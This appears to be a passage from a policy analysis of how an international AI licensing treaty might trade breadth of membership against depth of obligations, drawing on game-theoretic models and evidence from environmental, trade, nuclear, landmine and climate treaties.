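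Thompson and Verdier analyse the choice by its cost to a treaty's founding states. A single offer has to be generous enough for the most reluctant member, so the founders overpay everybody else. Separate agreements avoid this but take more negotiating. Suppose that nine states would each join for benefits worth 1, that a tenth state would need benefits worth 10, and that each agreement costs 10 to negotiate. A single offer to all ten would cost 110, and ten separate agreements would cost 119. A common agreement for the nine and a special one for the tenth would cost 39. Thompson and Verdier expect founders to combine common and special agreements when the costs of overpayment and negotiation are both high, and to leave out states that are too expensive to attract. They also expect the common agreement to be shallow.

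The evidence from actual treaties is mixed. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a working paper on trade, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge report that the few studies comparing treaties with one another find little sign of a tradeoff, which they consider consistent with Gilligan's argument. But they argue that GATT and the WTO did less for trade as they gained members, because both decide by consensus. GATT is one of Gilligan's own examples of a treaty whose founders welcomed reluctant states.

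Castro (2013), in *Regime design and cooperation*, used expert assessments of 23 environmental regimes to study the effects of giving members different duties. Castro separated differences in the central obligations from differences in how states carry them out, such as later deadlines or softer reporting rules. States ratified on average 6.6 years sooner when the central obligations differed. Differences in deadlines and reporting had no clear effect on the speed of ratification, and neither kind of difference clearly increased the share of relevant states that joined. Weak evidence also suggested that regimes with separate categories of member did less to solve the problem. Negotiators may offer special terms where agreement is hardest, so these figures don't establish cause and effect. Castro also warns that states with easier terms will lobby to keep them.

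### Which licensing duties could vary

Deadlines are the easiest part of a duty to vary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes how national regulation could develop in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before they start. Regulators could later gain the power to block a model's release. Parties to a treaty could go through these stages at different speeds. A five-year delay would pose little risk in a country with no frontier developer, and would give its government time to build a competent regulator. In a country with a leading developer, the same delay could cover several generations of models. A treaty could therefore end the delay as soon as a company in the country plans a training run above the threshold.

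Members could also have different thresholds for the size of system that needs a licence, but this is riskier. Suppose a treaty required a licence above 10²² FLOP in some countries and only above 10²⁵ in others. A developer could avoid needing a licence for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run by moving it to a country with the higher threshold. The parties could limit this by requiring their companies to hold a licence wherever they train. Letting each state keep the threshold in its own law would be simpler, but it would give up much of the treaty's depth. Scholefield and colleagues found that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing legislation.

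A member's reporting and inspection duties can reasonably depend on what it has to inspect. Belfield would have auditors examine the largest data centres. A country with none would have little to report, although the other parties would still need some way to confirm that it had none.

States could also differ in who grants the licence. A small country might accept licences from another party's regulator instead of creating its own. Gilligan suggests that the European Union may have had a similar motive when it moved from identical rules towards mutual recognition, under which members accept one another's standards. But if every party recognised every other party's licences, developers would apply to the most lenient regulator, so the arrangement would work only if all regulators had to apply the same minimum criteria.

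Those minimum criteria are the hardest duty to vary. In the lake example, the keen states can make up for some of state 5's pollution by cutting more of their own. But stricter testing in France would not make a model safer if a developer elsewhere had released it after weak tests. Even in Gilligan's treaty of five, state 5 causes about 98 per cent of the harm that state 1 still suffers from the others. If the danger from AI depends mainly on the weakest regulator, easier criteria for a reluctant state with a frontier developer would leave most of the danger in place. Developers in stricter countries would also press their own governments for the same terms.

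This limits how far Gilligan's solution can help. The governments most likely to ask for easier criteria are those whose developers would bear the burden of meeting them, and those are the developers that most need to meet them. Governments without such developers could have easier terms at little risk, but they have less reason to ask. If Castro's results also hold for AI, later deadlines and lighter reporting would do little to speed up ratification either.

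There is still a case for national discretion. Methods for testing AI systems are immature, so a treaty that fixed one method could spread a mistake to every country. Governments that used different methods could learn from one another's results. Countries also have different legal systems and may want to license different things. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which four would have an authority approve training runs in advance and two would license developers or users.

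A treaty might therefore fix the level of safety and let each state choose how to reach it. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft propose this arrangement for climate policy in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*. All countries would commit to the same carbon price, but each could impose it through a tax, a market in emission permits or both. A common price makes it easy for each country to offer "I will if you will". This arrangement would be harder to copy for AI. Other governments can check a carbon price, but no comparable number exists for the safety of a model, so a government could adopt a lenient procedure and maintain that it met the common standard. Somebody, such as the international body that Trager and colleagues propose, would have to judge whether different procedures were equally strict.

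## What the record of past treaties shows

Models can show how a demanding treaty might lose members, but not how often real treaties do. Researchers have looked for a tradeoff between breadth and depth in environmental and trade agreements and reached different conclusions. Arms treaties are too few for the same kind of statistical analysis, but they are relevant because, as in AI, a handful of states matter far more than the rest.

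### Environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties by 2006. Any country could in principle join any of these treaties, and the totals ran from 1 to 180. The researchers recorded whether each treaty contained features such as numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement, or financial and technical help for members. They then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the number of ratifications, allowing for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

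Bernauer and colleagues expected targets, monitoring and enforcement to put countries off, since each requires a government to spend money or give up some freedom. Only targets had a clear effect. Treaties with specific numerical targets had about 30 per cent fewer ratifications than otherwise similar treaties. In a working paper with almost the same title, they had estimated the reduction at about 13 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. In the table, which compares the two versions, "n.s." marks estimates that chance alone could easily have produced.

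| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications, published version | Change in ratifications, working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | −13% (n.s.) |
| Monitoring | +6% (n.s.) | +9% (n.s.) |
| Enforcement | +6% (n.s.) | +1% (n.s.) |
| Help for all members | +79% | +81% |
| Help for developing countries | +648% | +446% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −47% |

The two estimates for targets are both imprecise, and their ranges overlap. Based on the standard errors, the published result is compatible with a loss of 4 to 49 per cent, and the working paper's result with anything from a 37 per cent loss to a 23 per cent gain. The working paper also accounted for more features at once, including voting rules, regular meetings and three separate kinds of dispute settlement. That may not explain the gap, since the published version's main results held when some of these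 features were added. Numerical targets probably reduce a treaty's membership somewhat, but the figure of 30 per cent is too imprecise to rely on.

The same caution applies to monitoring and enforcement. The published estimates are consistent with anything from a loss of about a fifth of ratifications to a gain of more than two fifths. Bernauer and colleagues also admit that many of these clauses may be little more than nominal, and a government has no reason to avoid an enforcement clause that it expects nobody to use. Their yes-or-no coding cannot distinguish strong clauses from weak ones. They tried finer scales, but most treaties did not fit them and the coding became unreliable. The study is therefore weak evidence about a licensing treaty that would put foreign inspectors inside data centres.

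One result does hint at a wider tradeoff. Treaties with their own secretariat had about a third fewer ratifications. Bernauer and colleagues had expected a secretariat to attract members by helping them with their duties. They suggest that governments may create new secretariats mainly for more ambitious treaties, which would make a secretariat a sign of depth.

The features associated with more ratifications were dispute settlement and, above all, help for members. In the published version, a procedure for settling disputes was associated with 29 per cent more ratifications. Treaties that offered help to developing countries had about seven and a half times as many ratifications as otherwise similar treaties that did not. The Montreal Protocol, for example, combines numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement with a fund that pays developing countries to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals.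 The statistical model predicted 145 ratifications for it, and it had 164.

That estimate probably overstates how much help increases membership. Negotiators are most likely to offer help when they need both rich and poor countries to join, so the wish for many members may partly explain the offer of help. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this but found no way to correct for it. Only 25 of the treaties coded for the working paper offered help specifically to developing countries. Still, the effect was larger among the poorest countries, as one would expect if the money mattered. For AI licensing, this evidence is most relevant to governments that lack the staff to run a regulator, and less relevant to those that stay out to protect a leading developer.

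Counting ratifications also gives every country the same weight. The Kyoto Protocol has 109 ratifications in these data, although it set emission targets only for a listed group of countries and the United States never ratified it. Bernauer and colleagues repeated their analysis for rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies, and their main findings held. But a treaty can be widely ratified by rich countries and still lack the one whose absence matters most.

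### Trade agreements

Trade researchers can measure how much a treaty changes what its members do, which environmental researchers usually cannot. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge distinguish what an agreement requires on paper from its actual effect, and they measure the effect. They use a gravity model, a standard tool for estimating how much two countries would be expected to trade. If two members of the GATT trade more than the model predicts, they attribute the difference to membership. Their main analysis covers 1948 to 2012 and has about 681,000 observations, each recording one country's imports from another in one year. It controls for lasting features of each pair of countries and for anything that changed in either country from year to year.

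*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, by Bearce and Eldredge, concludes in both its 2021 draft and its later journal version that the GATT and the WTO did less for trade as they grew. The GATT's effect was largest in 1948, when it had ten members and raised trade between any two of them by about 20 per cent. By the mid-1960s it had about 60 members, and its effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The WTO opened in 1995 with 98 members by the paper's count and raised trade by about 48 per cent, but this effect had faded by 2005, when it had about 148. The 48 per cent comes from the draft's text, while the coefficients in its table imply that trade nearly doubled. The effect falls steeply in both cases.

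Bearce and colleagues argue that because the GATT relied on consensus, new rules became harder to agree on as it grew, and governments that had cut their tariffs could protect their industries in other ways, such as by undervaluing their currencies. Consensus also weakened enforcement. The WTO made rulings harder to block, but each member could still veto the appointment of appeal judges. The United States did so until only one judge was left in December 2019, too few to hear a case. The WTO's first big round of negotiations, which began in 2001, ended without agreement after 14 years.

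The evidence that membership becomes less valuable as a treaty grows is stronger for the WTO than for the GATT. In the main analysis, the estimated decline for the GATT is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could be chance. With another dataset and a less strict model, the GATT's decline is clear. With a method that also counts pairs of countries that trade little or nothing, the GATT has no measurable effect at any size, while the WTO's effect still fades somewhere above 125 members. Membership also rose in most years, so anything else that gradually made membership less valuable would look like an effect of size, and better statistics may not solve this problem.

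Growth in membership did not always prevent deeper rules. The negotiations that created the WTO lasted more than seven years and involved about a hundred governments, yet they produced much stricter commitments than the GATT's. Bearce and colleagues attribute the stricter commitments to pressure from the United States and the European Community. On average, the WTO's estimated effect on trade was about twice the GATT's, even though the WTO had more members.

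The consensus problem would be serious for AI licensing, because the parties would need to keep lowering any computation threshold as algorithms improve. If 150 parties all had to agree each time, one refusal would block the change and the treaty would become shallower. Majority voting would avoid this but might drive away states that fear being outvoted. Bernauer and colleagues expected that reaction in environmental treaties, but their working paper found that treaties with majority voting had about 49 per cent more ratifications, though this estimate is also imprecise. Governments may worry more about being outvoted on what their leading AI companies can build than on environmental rules.

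Chacha and Nussipov (2021), in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the tradeoff between breadth and depth depends on when and how states negotiate. A large group making its first agreement has widely differing preferences, which discourages deep commitments. By the second agreement, the same group has learned from the first and can make deeper commitments. The tradeoff should also disappear when a regional bloc negotiates with an outside country, because the bloc's institutions narrow the differences between its members and the talks resemble a two-party negotiation. Their tests on 234 trade agreements supported these claims.

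An AI licensing treaty would be a first agreement, the kind in which research on past treaties finds a tradeoff between breadth and depth. The results favour starting with modest duties and adding to them later. But members of a follow-up agreement have already shown that they are willing to cooperate, and the least willing governments may never have joined the first one, so selection could explain part of what looks like learning. A gradual approach also takes time, and AI negotiators may not have as much of it as trade negotiators did.

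### Why the results can all be right

Bernauer and colleagues ask whether certain clauses reduce membership, while Bearce and colleagues ask whether a growing membership reduces a treaty's effect. A treaty could keep all its strict clauses, attract 150 members and then fail because its members never agree to enforce or update it. That treaty would be evidence against the tradeoff by the first study's measure and evidence for it by the second's.

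Neither study measures depth against what a state would have done without the treaty. A treaty can set a very specific numerical target that requires nothing new of its members. A trade agreement can also have little effect, even if it requires a great deal, because its members find ways around it.

Another difficulty is that researchers who study ratification see only the treaties that governments concluded. Suppose governments negotiate twenty treaties, each of which could attract 100 members without inspections, and consider adding inspections to all of them. In ten cases, inspections would not deter any members, so the negotiators keep them. In the other ten, inspections would drive away 40 members, so the negotiators remove them. All twenty treaties then attract 100 members. A researcher who compares the ten treaties with inspections to the ten without will find no difference and may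 conclude that inspections do not reduce membership.

Bernauer and colleagues considered this problem and doubted that it badly distorts their results. They argue that if negotiators had removed everything that any government disliked, all treaties would attract similar numbers of members, whatever their features. That answers only the extreme version of the objection, because negotiators can remove the clauses that would deter the most states and still produce treaties that differ widely in their appeal. Bernauer and colleagues accept that they probably underestimate how much specific targets, and perhaps monitoring and enforcement, deter states. They also accept that the tradeoff may operate earlier, when governments choose which problems to negotiate about.

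In past environmental treaties, the monitoring clauses that negotiators chose to keep did little visible harm to membership. The designers of an AI licensing treaty would still be deciding which clauses to include, so they cannot conclude from this record that they could add any clause they liked and expect the same states to ratify the treaty.

### Nuclear weapons

The number of members in an arms treaty can be a poor measure of how much the treaty controls. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, bans its members from developing, testing, producing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. According to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), it has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, together a majority of the world's countries. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Democracy Now!'s *100+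 Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection, are also absent.

The text of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is extremely strict, but its central ban has almost no depth for the states that have accepted it, because none of them has nuclear weapons and nearly all had already promised not to acquire any. At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, the parties adopted a declaration by consensus and agreed to set up a system to help victims of nuclear weapons and testing. They put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

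Supporters would say this misses the ban's purpose. They hope a large group of states can make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time, even in countries that refuse to join. Five years is too short to judge that hope, but the early signs are poor. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the UN General Assembly told the conference that the world's stockpile is likely to grow.

The older Non-Proliferation Treaty has roughly 190 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty brought in the five nuclear powers by letting them keep their weapons while they pursue negotiations on disarmament. All other parties must remain without nuclear weapons. This arrangement has given the treaty nearly universal membership, but also a lasting dispute over whether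 the five have met their obligations. Its latest review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Parties to the newer treaty banning nuclear weapons probably find consensus easier because the states that would have to disarm have not joined.

Neither of these treaties limits how many weapons the largest nuclear powers may have. New START, which had only two members, capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia until February 2026. It expired without a successor, leaving those forces without binding limits for the first time since 1972. A treaty between two dominant states can control most of the activity that matters, but it has no other members to sustain it if either state loses interest.

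These cases resemble AI licensing because a few states have most of the capability. A licensing treaty that attracted only countries without frontier developers would repeat the pattern of the nuclear ban. But a leading state would give up much less by joining a licensing treaty, because a licence lets a developer go ahead under conditions, while the nuclear ban would require a nuclear power to give up its weapons. The ban is therefore a better guide to proposals that would prohibit large training runs, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues, than to a treaty that required safety tests before release.

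The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain would also be hard to copy. The treaty was meant mainly to stop more countries from getting the bomb, which it could do while the five nuclear-weapon states kept theirs. Licensing is meant mainly to control the most capable AI systems, so an agreement that gave the lightest duties to the states already building them would have the least control over the developers that matter most. The treaty also limited its privileged group to states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967. A similar cutoff for AI would soon look arbitrary, because countries can join or leave the leading group within a few years.

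### Landmines

Until recently, the Mine Ban Convention was a more encouraging example of a treaty without the great powers. By the mid-1990s, UN talks on landmines had stalled because they required every state to agree, including the heaviest users. Canada and a group of small and middle-sized countries left that forum and wrote a complete ban, which 122 countries signed in Ottawa in December 1997. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), members may never use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they cannot opt out of any part of the ban when they join. The United States, China and Russia stayed out.

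Unlike the nuclear ban, the Mine Ban Treaty required many of its members to give up weapons they held. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. That figure may overstate the treaty's depth, since some countries might have destroyed old mines anyway, but it shows that a broad treaty can be demanding even when the strongest military powers refuse to join. One likely reason is that mines often kill people in the country whose own army laid them, so a government can gain from giving them up whatever its rivals do.

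By 2025 the Mine Ban Treaty had 166 parties, with 31 states outside it, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that five parties then gave notice of withdrawal: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. YubaNet puts the current membership at 162, so one more country has presumably joined since.

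All five border Russia, and all five said they were leaving because its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had changed their security (UN News, 2025). The convention's text was the same, but these governments would now have acted differently without it. In peacetime they may have had little use for mines, so the ban required little of them. Once they wanted mines for their own defence, the same ban became a deep commitment, and they left.

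A state's withdrawal cannot take effect while that state is at war, so Ukraine, which is also a party, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty until the fighting ended. The other parties rejected the suspension. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, they reaffirmed that the duties apply at all times, including during armed conflict, and several governments lodged formal objections.

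The dispute points to a difficult choice about escape clauses. Bernauer and colleagues cite several studies in which treaties with such clauses attracted more members, and a temporary exemption might have kept the five countries in the convention. But armies mostly want mines in wartime, so a wartime exemption would have removed much of the ban's value. A licensing treaty that let governments suspend licensing in an emergency would face the same problem, because the emergency they are most likely to claim is that a rival is pulling ahead.

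Only five of 166 members left, but they were the ones most exposed to a powerful outsider, which makes the loss more serious than its size suggests. Countries far from any likely war gave up little by staying. In AI, the exposed states would be those whose developers compete with developers outside the treaty, regardless of location. They could also leave more easily than Poland or Finland, because a country that has destroyed its mines must buy or build new ones, while a state that leaves a licensing treaty still has its chips, engineers and trained models.

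## What changed between the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement

Governments have adopted two very different treaties to limit greenhouse gas emissions, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. They negotiated both under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty that set broad aims and left binding targets for later.

People often describe Kyoto as narrow and deep, and Paris as broad and shallow, but Kyoto was narrow only in how many countries had to limit their emissions. It eventually had 192 parties, about as many as Paris, and only 37 countries took on binding limits for its first period, 2008 to 2012. China, India and Brazil all ratified it without having to limit their emissions.

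### What the two texts require

| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the targets | Governments bargained over them together | Each government sets its own |
| Who has a target | 37 industrialised countries in the first period | Every party |
| Legal force | A party must meet its target | A party must have a target and pursue measures towards it, but need not meet it |
| After a missed target | A larger cut in the next period and a ban on selling emission allowances | Review by a committee that cannot punish |
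| Needed to enter into force | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 55 parties with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions |
| Time from adoption to entry into force | Just over seven years | Under eleven months |

Kyoto's targets differed by country. The European Community had to cut its emissions to 8 per cent below their 1990 level, the United States to 7 per cent below, and Japan and Canada to 6 per cent below. Russia and Ukraine could emit as much as in 1990, Australia 8 per cent more and Iceland 10 per cent more. Countries could also pool their targets. The fifteen members of the European Community did so, which allowed Portugal to increase its emissions by 27 per cent while Germany cut its own by 21 per cent.

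Kyoto therefore already gave reluctant states easier terms, as Gilligan's model recommends. For some countries, the terms were so easy that the treaty had no depth. Russia's emissions had fallen by roughly a third after the Soviet economy collapsed, so its target required no cut and left it with allowances to sell.

Under the Paris Agreement, each party must "prepare, communicate and maintain" a nationally determined contribution, the climate target it sets for itself. It must submit a new one every five years, report its emissions and let experts review its progress. These duties are binding, but the target is only one that the party "intends to achieve". Each new contribution is supposed to go further than the last. The committee that oversees compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

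The difference in legal force affected how the United States could join. A treaty with binding targets would have needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate. On the last day in Paris, American negotiators insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the clause on economy-wide cuts by developed countries. President Obama then joined without a Senate vote, and later presidents could leave without one.

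Kyoto's rules for entry into force gave a few countries far more power than the similar rules in the Paris Agreement. In the emissions table attached to the protocol, the United States accounts for 36.1 per cent of the industrialised countries' total and Russia for 17.4 per cent. After the United States refused to ratify, the others had 63.9 per cent between them. Russia could then block the treaty alone, because the rest could not reach the required 55 per cent without it. Russia ratified on 18 November 2004, according to the United Nations treaty record, and Kyoto took effect 90 days later.

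### Why the United States stayed out and Canada left

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. It advised the government not to sign any climate treaty that required cuts from industrialised countries unless developing countries also accepted specific commitments in the same period. It also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy.

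The governments negotiating Kyoto had agreed in 1995 that developing countries would take on no new commitments. They could not keep that promise and also satisfy the US Senate. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it. In 2001 President Bush announced that the United States would not ratify it, citing the cost to the economy and the exemption for China and India.

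The American refusal shows a limit of Gilligan's argument, in which he counts only the pollution that a reluctant neighbour gives up. American senators also cared about industrial competition. They treated the exemption that made Kyoto acceptable to China and India as a reason to reject the treaty, so it helped to keep the largest industrialised emitter out.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, knowing that the United States would stay out. Its target was to cut emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but they rose well above the 1990 level. In December 2011 it gave notice of withdrawal. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would have meant sending about 14 billion Canadian dollars abroad to buy allowances. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first commitment period ended.

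Kyoto's penalties could do little about this. Under rules agreed after 1997, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. But Article 18 required an amendment before any penalty could bind, and the parties never adopted one. A country also had to consent in writing to its next target, so it could negotiate a looser one to offset the penalty or refuse a target. Canada could avoid the penalty by leaving, since Article 27 let any party withdraw on a year's notice after three years of membership.

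Like the countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty, Canada was unusually exposed to a powerful country outside the treaty. It sent most of its exports to the United States, whose companies faced no limit under Kyoto. That may have made Canada's target harder to defend at home, though a change of government and growing oil production in Alberta also mattered.

### What Kyoto achieved

All 36 countries that remained bound by their Kyoto targets met them. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* that nine emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference with allowances or credits from elsewhere, as the treaty permitted. Together, the 36 beat their combined target by about 2.4 billion tonnes a year. But the surplus allowances of former communist countries, whose emissions had fallen for reasons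 other than climate policy, came to about 2.2 billion tonnes a year. Much of the compliance record is therefore weak evidence about climate policy, as Downs and colleagues would have predicted.

Estimates of Kyoto's effect on emissions disagree. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success*, estimated that emissions in countries with targets were about 7 per cent lower than they would have been without the treaty. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, used a related method on the major emitters and found very little evidence of any reduction. Both studies use a weighted mix of countries without targets to estimate what each country would have emitted without the treaty. This is difficult because few such countries resemble Germany or Japan.

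Domestic emissions may also fall because of relocation, the movement of regulated activity to states without the same duties. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) tested this in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. They compared each country's domestic emissions with its carbon footprint, the emissions from making everything its people consume, including imports. A Kyoto target reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but did not reduce the footprint. Imported emissions rose by about 14 percentage points relative to domestic ones. Aichele and Felbermayr concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

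To allow for selection, Aichele and Felbermayr needed a variable that predicted whether a country had a Kyoto target but did not itself affect emissions. They used membership of the International Criminal Court, reasoning that some governments are more inclined to join treaties. In a second paper, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), they examined trade between pairs of countries and found that Kyoto caused a rise of about 8 per cent in the carbon contained in goods that countries with targets imported from countries without them.

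These results are good evidence of some relocation, but weaker evidence that it cancelled the whole gain. The estimate of no change in the footprint has a margin of error, and the first paper's data end just before the targets took effect. Kyoto's contribution is also hard to isolate because China joined the WTO in 2001 and its exports grew very fast in the same years. For treaty design, the most important point is that the relocation went to countries that were mostly parties to Kyoto. Near-universal membership did not prevent it because most members had no duty to limit their emissions.

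Governments also struggled to renew the targets. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take new ones for the second period, 2013 to 2020. Three quarters of the parties had to accept the amendment that set the new targets, and it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

### Harstad's model of pledge-and-review

The Paris Agreement uses pledge-and-review, in which each country announces its own target and the others examine it and wait for the next round. In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, Harstad (2020) asks why governments chose this method after Kyoto, even though many economists expected it to produce weaker targets.

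In Harstad's model, *xᵢ* is the amount by which country *i* cuts its emissions beyond what it would have done anyway. Relative to having no treaty, the country gains

*Uᵢ* = *α* × (the sum of *xⱼ* over all other members *j*) − *βxᵢ*²/2

The first term is the benefit of other members' cuts, and the second is the cost of its own. The full model also includes investment in clean technology, which Harstad folds into *α* and *β*. (A constant for later rounds of pledges is left out here.)

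The way countries bargain determines how much weight, *w*, each member's cut gives to the other members' interests. In Kyoto, governments made concessions in return for concessions, so Harstad approximates that treaty with *w* = 1. Under pledge-and-review, a country does not make its cut conditional on anyone else's, so *w* is smaller. It is still above zero, because a country that offers too little risks objections and delay. With *n* members, each cuts

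*x* = *w*(*n* − 1)*α*/*β*

If membership is fixed, a smaller *w* means smaller cuts and leaves everyone worse off. This is the usual criticism of Paris. But smaller duties also make it cheaper to join. Applying the participation constraint, Harstad finds that a treaty is stable only if

*n* ≤ 1 + 2/*w*

At *w* = 1, only three countries join, as in Barrett's model. The table shows what Harstad's formulas give for smaller weights, with cuts in units of *α*/*β* and gains in units of *α*²/*β*.

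| Weight on others' interests (*w*) | Members | Cut by each member | Total cuts | Gain to each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 2 | 42 | 38 |
| 1/97 | 195 | 2 | 390 | 386 |

Each member makes the same cut in every row. A lower weight reduces a member's cut, but a larger membership raises it because more countries benefit, and the two effects cancel out. They cancel exactly only if costs rise with the square of the cut. If costs rose more steeply, each member of the larger treaty would cut less, though Harstad finds that its members would still gain more.

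According to Harstad, governments chose the Kyoto method first because some countries would have taken part whatever the method, perhaps owing to other ties such as EU membership. If 37 countries are committed in this way and *w* = 1, each gains 648 under the Kyoto method, compared with 386 under a pledge-and-review treaty with 195 members. With only 28 committed countries, each gains 364.5 under the Kyoto method, and pledge-and-review becomes more attractive. Harstad suggests that the loss of countries such as Canada and Japan, along with the growth of China and other emerging economies, led governments to favor pledge-and-review.

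The same formulas imply that the switch could be bad for the climate. Under the Kyoto method, 28 committed countries would cut 27 units each, or 756 in total, while all 195 countries under pledge-and-review would cut only 390 in total. The 28 would still prefer to switch, because each would cut far less and the rest would stop free-riding. Harstad warns that committed countries tend to switch before doing so benefits the world as a whole. In the model, countries without commitments would rather keep the old treaty, as many developing countries wanted to do with Kyoto.

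The model also explains why the two agreements differ in enforcement. As in the tariff model, countries can keep small promises without heavy penalties, but Kyoto's larger demands needed legal force.

The explanation is coherent, but the two treaties are not a test of it, because Harstad built the model to fit five known facts about them. Harstad obtained the weight of 1/97 by working backwards from the Paris Agreement's 195 members. The model also treats countries as alike in most respects and omits payments to poorer countries, which both treaties used.

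### Whether repeated pledges become deeper

The Paris Agreement had 195 parties, counting the EU, until the United States withdrew for the second time. The country first withdrew in November 2020 and rejoined three months later. President Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, leaving 194 parties. Trump has also announced that the country will leave the UNFCCC. Only parties to the UNFCCC can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president might have to rejoin both.

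In *Participation, ambition and compliance*, Tørstad (2020) asked whether the Paris Agreement could escape the "effectiveness trilemma", the difficulty of getting broad participation, high ambition and good compliance together. Participation was already almost universal. To assess ambition, Tørstad used a formula for the agreement's effectiveness and found an important improvement on what would have happened without it. Tørstad also interviewed 21 climate negotiators and observers and judged the prospects for compliance moderately good. Tørstad concluded that Paris had the potential to overcome the trilemma.

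That forecast came before the first pledges had run their course. The evidence on compliance was also weak, since negotiators have reasons to think well of an agreement they helped to write. Tørstad, Hovi and colleagues later argued in *The Ambition Trap* (2025) that pressure for ever higher targets may lead governments to promise more than they can carry out. If many of them then fail, which Paris has no penalties to prevent, the pledges lose credibility.

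Supporters expect pledges to deepen with each round because governments see what others have promised, technology gets cheaper, and voters can compare the new target with the old one. Governments review their collective progress every five years, in what is called the global stocktake, before the next pledges are due.

The first decade of the Paris Agreement gives this view some support. When governments adopted it, their pledges implied warming of 3 to 3.5°C this century. By 2025, according to IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large*, the figure was 2.3 to 2.5°C. Projections based on existing policies had fallen from just below 4°C to 2.8°C. Changes in method make the comparison inexact, but they are unlikely to explain all of a fall this large.

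Researchers can't easily tell how much of this the Paris Agreement caused. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and countries would have built some of that capacity without a treaty. Because nearly every country joined, researchers also lack a good comparison group of non-members, which they had with Kyoto.

The most recent round of pledges is the strongest evidence against the view that commitments deepen steadily. New pledges were due in February 2025, but fewer than a third of the parties had submitted them by 30 September. In some summaries, the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) put expected warming 0.3°C lower than the year before at both ends of the range, but the report found that the new pledges had barely changed the outlook. A revised method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement, and the American withdrawal was about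 to cancel another 0.1°C.

UNEP's latest estimate, from October 2026, is higher again. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that current pledges imply warming of 2.6°C this century. The American exit could explain only part of the increase. About two thirds of countries have now submitted new pledges. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even if all of these countries met them, world emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15 per cent below the 2025 level. Emissions would need to be 45 per cent lower for warming to return to 1.5°C by the end of the century after a temporary overshoot.

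Existing policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming, and meeting the pledges would lower that by only 0.2°C. In 2015 the difference was at least half a degree. It has probably shrunk partly because governments have caught up with their earlier promises and partly because the newer promises require little of them.

Harstad's model suggests one reason a country might limit its investment in clean technology between rounds. A country that invests heavily can expect pressure to accept a tougher target next time, so it captures only part of the benefit. In the model, the extra investment that the treaty causes shrinks over each five-year period and reaches zero at the end. Longer periods would reduce this problem, but targets would stay out of date for longer.

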